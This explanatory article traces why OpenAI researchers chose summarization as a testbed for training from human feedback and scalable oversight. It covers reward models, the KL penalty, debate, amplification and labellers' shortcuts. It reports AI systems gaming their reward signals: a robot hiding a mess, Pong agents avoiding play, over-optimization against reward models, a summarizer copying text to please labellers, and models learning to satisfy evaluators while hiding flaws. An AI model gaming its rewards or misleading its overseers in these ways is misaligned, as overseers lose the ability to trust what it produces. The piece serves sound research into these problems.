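# Summarization as a testbed for AI alignment research: why it was chosen and what it contributed to commercial AI

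## What a testbed for human oversight is, and how training from human feedback works

Between 2019 and 2022, AI alignment researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used text summarization as their main task for developing a way to train AI systems on human judgments. AI alignment is the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The researchers wanted good summaries, but they also wanted a method that would also work on systems much more capable than the ones they had.

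A testbed is a task on which researchers try a method because they expect to learn something about harder or more dangerous cases.

### Why alignment researchers work on stand-in tasks

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems that outperform the people supervising them, but nobody had such a system to study when this work began. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) still gave the lack of such systems as the reason experiments on the problem are hard to design.

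In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI argued for improving existing AI systems instead of reasoning abstractly about systems that did not exist. They reasoned that researchers who work on real models find out what works and what fails, and have to keep pace with the rest of machine learning. They acknowledged that this approach never directly encounters problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

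Learning by trial and error can also do damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that tries a foolish move in an Atari game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground and an industrial control system may cause serious harm. Mistakes in summaries are among the less dangerous ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the factual mistakes of summarization models as "fairly low-risk and easy to spot".

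If any careful reader can spot an error in a summary, success at removing such errors is little evidence that the same methods would work on errors no reader can spot. Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of stronger systems to become subtler and more serious. Much of summarization's value as a testbed therefore depends on whether researchers could make summaries harder to check while keeping the mistakes harmless.

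### Judging the summary of a book one has not read

Suppose an AI system has written a one-page summary of a long novel, and a person who has not read the novel must rate the summary. She can tell whether the prose is clear and the events make sense together, but not whether the summary names the right murderer or omits a marriage that half the plot depends on.

To judge a summary of a book, a labeller has to read the book. The training books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) average more than 100,000 words, or nearly seven hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The team estimated that collecting data this way would cost over fifty times as much as its own approach, in which labellers did not have to read whole books during training.

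If developers settled for the quick rating and trained on it, the model would improve at whatever makes a summary look right to someone who has not read the book. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may learn to give answers that please the evaluator but contain systematic flaws where human judgment is weak.

Scalable oversight refers both to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily or cheaply evaluate and to the problem of finding such methods. Later papers trace the term to Amodei and colleagues, who were concerned with evaluations that take too much time or money to do often. In their example of an office-cleaning robot, a user could tell how well the robot had done by inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signals that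 are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can score well on that signal by sweeping the mess under a rug.

The meaning has since widened from the cost of supervision to include cases where a supervisor couldn't check an answer however long she had. Bowman and colleagues asked for supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) concerns tasks "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". Book summaries are hard to check mostly because reading the book takes time. This suits an experiment well, since researchers can pay a few people to read the book and use their verdict to test the cheaper supervision. But success with books is therefore weaker evidence about tasks that no available person has the skill to judge.

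### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses two models. The policy does the task, in this case writing summaries, and the reward model scores its outputs. Developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, so that its scores predict human preferences, and train the policy to produce outputs that score highly.

The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding its better attempts, and it can require hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, so paying people to grade them all would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people about a small sample, fitted a model to their answers and used it to grade the rest. They had in mind goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot write down as a formula, such as a robot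 scrambling an egg. Developers still reason this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a fast-growing practice of handing oversight to cheaper AI judges, but warns that these judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they grade.

The version that Stiennon and colleagues used to summarize Reddit posts shows the steps most plainly. Before the loop starts, developers take a language model already trained to predict the next word in a large body of text and train it further to imitate examples written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In this work the examples were reference summaries, the human-written summaries that come with a dataset. Reddit users had written them for their own posts.

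To begin the loop, the team sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the reference summaries. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. One model's summary covered the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another also mentioned that he would cycle there and felt nervous.

Next, a labeller reads the post and two summaries and picks the better one. The teams asked for comparisons because people find them easier than giving scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving an absolute score. That team had labellers choose the best of four outputs to get more information from each reading of the source text. Ouyang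 and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine outputs, which gives six pairwise comparisons for four outputs and 36 for nine.

The developers then build the reward model by copying the supervised model, adding a final layer that outputs a single number, and training the whole model until the summaries that labellers preferred tend to get higher scores.

The last step is to train the policy. It writes a summary one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, then adjusts the policy in small steps, making summaries that score better than expected more likely and those that score worse less likely. As the policy changes, its summaries become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, so the developers collect comparisons on the new summaries, retrain the reward model and repeat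 the process. Stiennon and colleagues did not keep to a strict cycle and revised their procedures as labels accumulated.

### What the two formulas do

For one comparison, let r_j be the score of the summary that the labeller preferred and r_k the score of the one she rejected. Training pushes the reward model towards higher values of

log σ(r_j − r_k)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression σ(r_j − r_k) is the reward model's predicted probability that a person will prefer summary j. Stiennon and colleagues print the logarithm as a loss without a minus sign. Since training makes a loss as small as possible, the sign has to be negative, as Ouyang and colleagues print it.

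If one summary scores 1 point higher than the other, the model predicts that a labeller will prefer it with probability σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, or 73% of the time. The predicted probability is 50% for equal scores, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses the higher-scoring summary, and training widens the gap a little. If she chooses the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores back towards each other about 2.7 times as hard.

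The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries score 0 on average. Christiano and colleagues compared the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. They also allowed for careless labellers by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, when the gap is 1, the higher-scoring option has about a 71% chance of being preferred.

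The second formula gives the reward on which the policy trains:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The fraction divides the probability that the policy π now gives to the summary by the probability that the supervised model π_SFT gave it before reinforcement learning began. The reward shrinks if the policy has made the summary more likely, because the logarithm is then positive, and grows if the policy has made it less likely. The developers choose β, which sets the size of this adjustment.

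For example, if a hypothetical summary has 40 tokens, training has made each of them 10% more likely, and β is 0.1, the deduction is 0.1 × 40 × log 1.1, or about 0.38. A summary that gained one point from the reward model would still come out ahead. If each token had become twice as likely, the deduction would be about 2.8, far more than the one-point gain.

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, so researchers call the term a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to discourage the policy from putting all its probability on one kind of output and to keep the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on summaries unlike these, and a policy can end up exploiting the errors. Training so hard against a reward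 model that its scores keep rising while human ratings fall is called over-optimization. In their 2019 work, Ziegler and colleagues measured the distance from the pretrained model instead. For some tasks, their labellers judged only the style of a text, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

Neither formula can correct a bad comparison. Saunders and colleagues observed that training from human feedback depends on people's ability to demonstrate good outputs and to evaluate them. When the labeller cannot tell which book summary is accurate, the reward model learns from her mistakes, and training then steers the policy towards the kind of summary she wrongly preferred. RLHF alone therefore does not solve scalable oversight, though several proposed solutions use it as a component.

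### The projects and two questions about them

Five projects mark the route from games to assisted evaluation:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and Google's laboratory DeepMind, train agents for Atari games and simulated robots on comparisons of short video clips.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues take the method to language, with tasks in continuing a text in a given style and in summarizing.
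- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues concentrate on summaries of Reddit posts.
- 2021: Wu and colleagues move to whole books by recursive task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones, repeatedly, until a person can judge each piece.
- 2022: Saunders and colleagues train models to write critiques of summaries, so that people can find flaws more easily. They use supervised fine-tuning on human examples for this, without reinforcement learning.

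Also in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to the general run of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models.

Whether summarization was a good choice for this sequence depends on whether it resembled the dangerous cases closely enough for its lessons to carry over, and on whether another task would have taught more.

A method that makes models do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Capabilities spillover, which some authors call capabilities externalities, is the part of a safety project's results that makes AI systems more capable, useful or profitable. Amodei and colleagues predicted some of it in 2016, writing that learning from sparse feedback would probably help reinforcement learning apart from any benefit to safety. A stronger criticism is that scalable oversight is itself late-stage capabilities research, because it removes an obstacle that developers of very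 capable systems would have to clear anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists this criticism among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against the field, along with the opposing claim that nobody can supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight.

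## Choosing the task: the candidates and the reasons for summarization

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, had been writing about the idea since 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He later recalled that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to before then, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Because of these practical doubts, they took little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people cannot evaluate the work at all. A first testbed had to address these doubts. Over the next few years Christiano and his colleagues tried several tasks, but each left out something they wanted to study.

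### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues chose seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks that other researchers already used to test reinforcement learning, all of them scored by a program. They hid the score from the agent, trained it only on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long, and then used the score to measure how much it had learned. They also removed accidental hints about the goal, such as ending an episode when the robot falls over, which some of the standard tasks do.

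On the robot exercises, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true score. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to follow.

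Labellers needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing. This eased the worry about cost, at least for goals that a person can recognise in a two-second clip. The method also produced behaviour that had no programmed score. After 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips and land upright.

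Researchers could use games and robot tasks to test whether an agent learns a goal from human choices, because they could check the result against the hidden score. These tasks could not show what happens when a labeller misses something important, since nearly everything that mattered was visible on the screen. The standard robot tasks deduct points for large forces at the joints, which a person watching a video cannot see, so the team removed that deduction.

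### Real people or a program in their place

Christiano had considered a cheaper first project in which a program would stand in for hired human labellers. It would have shown that an agent can learn from a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

The team used both simulated and human labellers, so the 2017 results give some idea of what a project with only simulated labels would have missed. The simulated labeller always preferred the clip with the higher hidden score. On the robot exercises, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. On most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

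But agents sometimes learned better from people's judgments than from the score. Labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which a simulated robot called Ant stood upright, and the robot learned markedly better from their labels than from simulated ones. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random has trouble passing other cars. People rewarded any progress towards passing one, and the agent they trained beat a standard algorithm trained on the true score. People also labelled less regularly than a program would. One robot's progress was uneven because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

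Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison in language in 2019. They first replaced human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. A language model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on its score. They then trained a model on real people's choices of the more positive text, and labellers preferred its output to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of cases. Part of the gap probably comes from applying a classifier trained on product reviews to passages from books, and the winning model was judged by the same pool of labellers it had learned from. Still, the classifier had missed much of what people meant by "positive".

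### Puzzles that a program can take apart

Neither games nor simulated labellers addressed tasks too large for a person to judge. Christiano's main proposal for such tasks was iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested it on five puzzles.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current AI model, and combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one step. At first the model's answers are random and don't help, so the person can only answer simple questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. Once it handles simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model trains on those answers in turn. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating what an enormous team of people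 could do by dividing up the work.

One of the five puzzles gives the model a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position and asks where a given item will be after up to 64 applications of the rule. A question about 64 applications splits naturally into asking where the item is after 32 and where an item starting from that place ends up after another 32. Halving six times leaves a single application, which anyone can look up. Another puzzle asks for the distance between two points in a network.

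The models learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the answers.

However, a hand-written algorithm split the puzzles, and no people took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the puzzles do not "shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They chose puzzles whose answers a program can compute so that the experiments would be easy to run and check, but they intended the method for tasks where no program or person can supply the answer.

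### A debate about handwritten digits

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed another way to help a judge who can't evaluate an answer on her own. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose she asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. She might not have thought of any of this, but she can follow each step. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

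The paper sorts tasks by how much help the judge needs, using ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Let H(q) stand for the judge answering question q by herself. This corresponds to tasks that people can do and therefore demonstrate. If an AI system proposes an answer x and the judge only checks it, the system can handle questions where

∃x H(q, x)

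which means that there is some x the judge would rightly accept. The backflip belongs here, since people can recognise one without being able to control the robot's joints. If a second system may then object with y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so x has to survive every possible objection. Each further round of argument adds another step. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

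Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. One debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number, a count no judge could check. The debater must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and the opponent says which. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues described these results as only analogies, and said experiments were needed to find out whether debate works with human judges.

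Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The researchers eventually wanted to hold debates in ordinary language, but they used images because the dialogue systems of 2018 were far below human performance and hard to evaluate.

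The digit game left out the hardest part of a real debate, because the pixels that debaters revealed could not be false. Irving and colleagues noted that debate only works if the evidence meets that condition. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda by Jan Leike and others, called the results promising but raised two doubts. It asked whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when the judge cannot readily check the facts, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Experiments with a classifier as the judge could not settle either question.

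### The move to language

Christiano had meant to work on language much sooner. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later first author of the GPT-2 paper, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, a type of neural network common in language models before the transformer. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano planned to finish a version of human feedback with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later said both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

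Geoffrey Irving also joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important area to work on. In 2018 he started a larger team. Much of its work was building the software for training large language models on human feedback, while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The team's first result was the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

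Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team wrote the 2020 paper on summaries under him. Some members then began applying the method to products, and others turned to tasks where people need an AI system's help to judge the work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, took over the team.

The order of the testbeds partly reflects what the models could do at the time. Games came first because reinforcement learning already worked on them. The puzzles and digits came next because the proposals they tested needed systems that could ask questions, answer them and argue, which language models could not yet do well.

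### Dialogue, translation and question answering

By 2019 researchers had several language tasks to choose from. Stiennon and colleagues list earlier projects that trained models on human feedback in dialogue, translation, story generation, review generation and evidence extraction, among others. Neither their paper nor that of Ziegler and colleagues compares summarization with these alternatives one by one, but some of the considerations are clear.

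Dialogue was the closest to what alignment researchers eventually wanted, since debate and amplification both involve an exchange between people and AI systems. Ziegler and colleagues called interactive tasks such as dialogue "particularly relevant" to making models more capable. The goal of a conversation is difficult to define without the human participant, and a long conversation can lead a model away from the kind of text it trained on. Dialogue has a drawback as a testbed, because a reply in an open conversation has no source text to check it against. If a chatbot claims that a medicine is safe for children, the labeller has to know whether that is true or look it up, whereas the source text gives her everything she needs to check a summary.

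Translation also had a long research history, and Kreutzer and colleagues had used human ratings to train a translation system in 2018. It suits the study of oversight well because a reader who knows only English cannot tell whether an English translation is faithful, but a bilingual reader can. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano recommended experiments with this structure, though he did not mention translation. Lay people would judge an AI system's answers in a field they do not know, and experts would then mark the result. He also suggested having people who cannot see train a model to describe images. The practical objection to translation is that the labellers and the researchers checking them would have to know both languages.

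Question answering was already in use as a testbed for debate. Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2019 that question-answering systems generalize better when debaters quote passages from a source text to support competing answers. Ziegler and colleagues cited this as an encouraging sign, but conceded that language models were unlikely to be ready for debate or amplification in general. Question answering is also an awkward test of learning from preferences. A program can grade answers to questions with known answers, so human preferences aren't needed, and on other questions the labeller may be no better able than the model to judge the answer.

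### Were the style tasks too easy?

Before turning to summaries, Ziegler and colleagues tried human feedback on a simpler language task. They gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and had it write about the next 24 tokens. Labellers chose from four continuations, picking the most positive and happy in one version of the task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

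In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. Before training for positive text, the model continued the excerpt with one of the visitors introducing herself. After the training, it had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

Labellers preferred the text of the model trained on 5,000 choices per task to the untuned model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Each percentage comes from 1,024 excerpts, with the majority vote of three labellers deciding each excerpt.

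The tasks were probably too easy to teach much about oversight. Labellers preferred the model trained on 20,000 choices over the one trained on 5,000 by only 52% to 48% for positive text and 53% to 47% for description. Collecting fresh comparisons while the policy trained also made no clear difference, though it had mattered a great deal in the 2017 games. Without fresh comparisons, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept up endless rallies.

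Ziegler and colleagues offered a likely explanation for why the style tasks needed so little data. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If a pretrained model already has something like the concept of cheerful prose, a few thousand human choices only have to identify it. The style tasks also gave a model little opportunity to mislead anyone, because a happy sentence has no facts to get wrong and a labeller can take in all of it at a glance.

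The tasks did have some value as a rehearsal, because the team learned early from them how noisy such labels are. Even on these tasks, two of the researchers judging the same four continuations for positive sentiment picked the same one only 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

In the positive-text task, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the worst possible ratings while keeping its text fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They proposed that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, much as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory.

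The 88% success rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because workers from the same labelling company supplied the training choices and judged the result. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such a result shows that a model has learned to please its labellers, not that the labellers' choices capture what the researchers care about. Those choices and the researchers' aims probably differ little for cheerful prose, but they did differ in the summarization half of the same paper, where labellers favoured models that mostly copied sentences. Summarization was the harder task and the results were worse, but the team learned more about human feedback from it.

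### The reasons the teams gave at the time

Ziegler and colleagues moved to language partly because people often use it to express complex information about their values. They argued that people are likely to need language to specify complicated goals to AI systems in real-world settings, and that it matters most when the system must also communicate back so that people can supervise it better. They also pointed out that safety methods such as amplification, debate and Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, require communication between people and models.

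In the same passage, they also called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they explained that supervised training alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that reinforcement learning on automatic scores can make the text worse. Improving the models was therefore one of their stated purposes in 2019.

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization because they wanted short-term progress towards training models on what people actually care about. The task had a long history in the field, so datasets, methods and strong baselines already existed. It was also subjective, and they believed the quality of a summary was hard to measure without human judgment. The usual automatic metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and critics had found that its scores often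 didn't match human readers' judgments.

Summarization has no good automatic score. This makes it a fair test of human feedback, because a developer with a reliable formula for quality would not need labellers. It also makes the results harder to interpret than those of the Atari experiments, which had a hidden score. Researchers can check human judgments of summaries only against more careful human judgments.

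The subjectivity of summarization was a drawback as well as a reason for choosing it. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues complained that a labeller often has to choose between summaries with different faults, one inaccurate and another incomplete, and that honest labellers then disagree. They thought it better, where possible, to design less ambiguous tasks, such as asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary. A year later the successor team kept summarization and worked on getting labellers to agree.

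Stiennon and colleagues mentioned that errors in summaries are harmless, but only to contrast them with the mistakes they expected from stronger systems. Readers sometimes count this among the reasons for choosing summarization. It is a sensible reason, and the team may well have had it in mind, but they did not present it as one.

### Reasons given later, and reasons readers infer

In 2023, Christiano defended the earlier decision to work on human feedback. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solution. Debate and recursive reward modelling also build directly on a reward learned from an expensive overseer. And by turning ideas into working systems, researchers gain skills that will help with later proposals, even quite different ones. In his 2021 interview with Filan, he had described learning from people's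 comparisons as "the most basic thing you can do". He liked that it makes its one assumption obvious, namely that the person can tell which of two behaviours is better.

These are all reasons to begin with human feedback, but they apply to dialogue as well as to summarization. They also depend on the more ambitious methods becoming practical soon afterwards, which Christiano has admitted he misjudged. He expected debate and task decomposition to start working in interesting ways on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

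Stiennon and colleagues gave short-term progress as their reason for choosing summarization, and other explanations are inferences from the record. One is that the task can be made harder simply by lengthening the text, until it is no longer practical for a labeller to read it. The researchers were thinking about long documents by 2018. The amplification paper discusses questions about a hundred-page design document, with a person who sees only small parts of it at a time. The debate paper uses the example of asking for a hundred-page report on the effects of quantitative easing. The same group later moved on to whole books, but that doesn't show that they chose Reddit posts as a step toward books.

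The inference that researchers chose summarization for its commercial usefulness is more contentious. Businesses want summaries, the 2019 paper openly aimed at capability, and by Christiano's account the 2020 work brought the method to a point where it seemed ready for production. This is good evidence that the researchers knew the work would be useful, but weaker evidence about why they preferred summaries to other language tasks. Dialogue had at least as much commercial promise, and Ziegler and colleagues had singled it out as relevant to capability. A separate group, Böhm and colleagues, also trained a summarization model on human ratings in 2019, using 2,500 ratings of news article summaries, so the task evidently attracted researchers in the field for ordinary scientific reasons. A commercial motive is still possible, since research papers seldom mention one.

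### The candidates compared

The entries below are judgments based on the results above, because the 2017–2020 papers do not rank the candidates against a common list of criteria. The entries on commercial value are the most speculative and refer to what a company might have expected around 2019. "Stronger judge" means a person or program that can reliably grade the work after the ordinary judge has graded it. Translation comes closest to summarization, but its main disadvantage is that it requires bilingual labellers.

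| Candidate | Real human judgment | Checkable by a stronger judge | Cheap to label | Within the models' reach | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games and simulated robots | Yes | Yes, by the hidden score | Yes, 3–5 seconds per comparison | Yes, with some failures | Low |
| Simulated labellers | No | Yes, by the known score | Almost free | Yes | None directly |
| Algorithmic puzzles | No | Yes, by computing the answer | Almost free | Yes | None directly |
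| Debate about digits | No, a classifier judged | Yes, by the whole image | Almost free | Yes | None directly |
| Continuing text in a style | Yes | Hardly, since it is a matter of taste | Yes, a few lines to read | Yes, with 5,000 choices | Modest |
| Dialogue | Yes | Partly, as there is often no source text | Depends on the topic | Poor in 2018, improving afterwards | High |
| Translation | Yes | Yes, by a bilingual reader | No, labellers need two languages | Yes | High |
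| Question answering | Yes, where no program can mark the answer | Yes, if experts know the answer | Depends on the question | Partly | High |
| Summaries of short texts | Yes | Yes, by a careful reader of the text | Fairly, but labellers must read the text | Partly in 2019, yes in 2020 | Moderate to high |

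## Choosing the texts and training the labellers

The models had only a limited ability to write short summaries in 2019, and the labellers' judgments hid how the first attempt failed. Ziegler and colleagues used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles, and its reference summaries are based on the highlights that the news sites published with them. TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", contains Reddit posts with the posters' own short versions. The policy started as the version of GPT-2 used in the style tasks. It received up to 500 tokens of a text and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens.

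Labellers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices. The labellers made many of them while the policy was training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during that period.

### A policy that copied

Three labellers compared the policy's summary with the human-written reference summary for each of 1,024 texts, and the majority preferred the policy's for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying. When they examined the summaries, they saw that the policy copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

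They also included lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text as its summary. Labellers preferred lead-3 to the policy on both datasets. The percentages below give the share of texts for which a majority of labellers chose the first of the two summaries compared.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy over reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Policy over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
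| Policy over lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 over reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Policy with 60,000 choices over policy with 30,000 | 40% | 62% |

A summarizer trained on 60,000 human choices did worse than a very simple rule. Extra data did not reliably help, although the team suspected that noise had distorted that comparison.

The policy varied which sentences it copied. On news articles, its summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". It also skipped greetings at the start of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers", but they could not attribute this skipping to human feedback, because the model skipped these openings even before that training.

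The one real advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found only supported statements in 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The supervised model paraphrased more, but it introduced errors by swapping names or merging separate sentences into false statements. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model produced a policy that copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

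The researchers found the problem by reading the summaries. ROUGE scores would not have resolved the question, because they ranked the copying policy below the supervised model on both datasets, the reverse of the labellers' ranking, and on news they ranked lead-3 above nearly everything.

### The labellers' shortcut

The instructions told labellers to mark a summary down if it contained information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word. The instructions did not mention copying. A labeller can check a copied sentence by finding it in the text, but to check a paraphrase she has to understand both the text and the summary and decide whether they agree. Labellers who mainly look for copied sentences can therefore work quickly and seldom approve a falsehood.

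Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. They had first considered whether the labellers reinforced copying without meaning to. The pretrained model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so labellers who penalized inaccuracy would have reinforced copying. But this does not explain why labellers also preferred lead-3 to summaries that people had written.

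Two of the researchers chose among the same four options as the labellers on 100 queries per task, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. For Reddit summaries, an appendix table shows that the two researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%. The main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and labellers, but in the table that is the rate between two labellers.

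The correction changes how the numbers can be interpreted. In the earlier task of choosing cheerful text, a labeller agreed with a researcher (44%) more often than with another labeller (38%), roughly as one would expect if labellers were trying to judge as the researchers did but with more random error. For summaries, labellers instead agreed more often with one another than with the researchers, as they would if many of them relied on the same shortcut. The figures involving researchers have margins of error of about five points, so this is supporting evidence at best.

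Collecting labels during training made the problem harder to catch. Scale had to return answers quickly and assessed its workers while they were labelling, so bad answers could be used to train the reward model before anyone identified the worker who gave them. The company mostly tested freelancers on hidden questions to which several trusted labellers had given the same answer. This test removes careless workers, but it would not detect a habit that the trusted labellers shared.

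### Changing the texts

Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit posts but stopped training on news, mainly because simple copying does too well on CNN/Daily Mail. Their own labellers also gave lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. The lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their average to 5.68, still slightly ahead.

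Stiennon and colleagues then read the judgments to check whether the labellers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 cases, a labeller had rated lead-3 at least three points above the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because news sites write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. They judged that the labellers had been reasonable and that the highlights were poor reference summaries.

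This partly excuses the labellers of 2019 for news, but not for Reddit, where they preferred lead-3 to the posters' own summaries 97% of the time. The 2020 labellers gave low ratings to opening sentences copied from Reddit posts. In one post, a woman describes a happy year-long relationship and then complains that her boyfriend neglects her and his doctorate for a video game. A summary copied from the first two sentences included only that the relationship was going well. A labeller gave it 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall.

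The team cut the dataset from about 3 million posts to 123,169. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, along with posts on subjects such as suicide. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships, which is a narrow range of writing for developing a general method.

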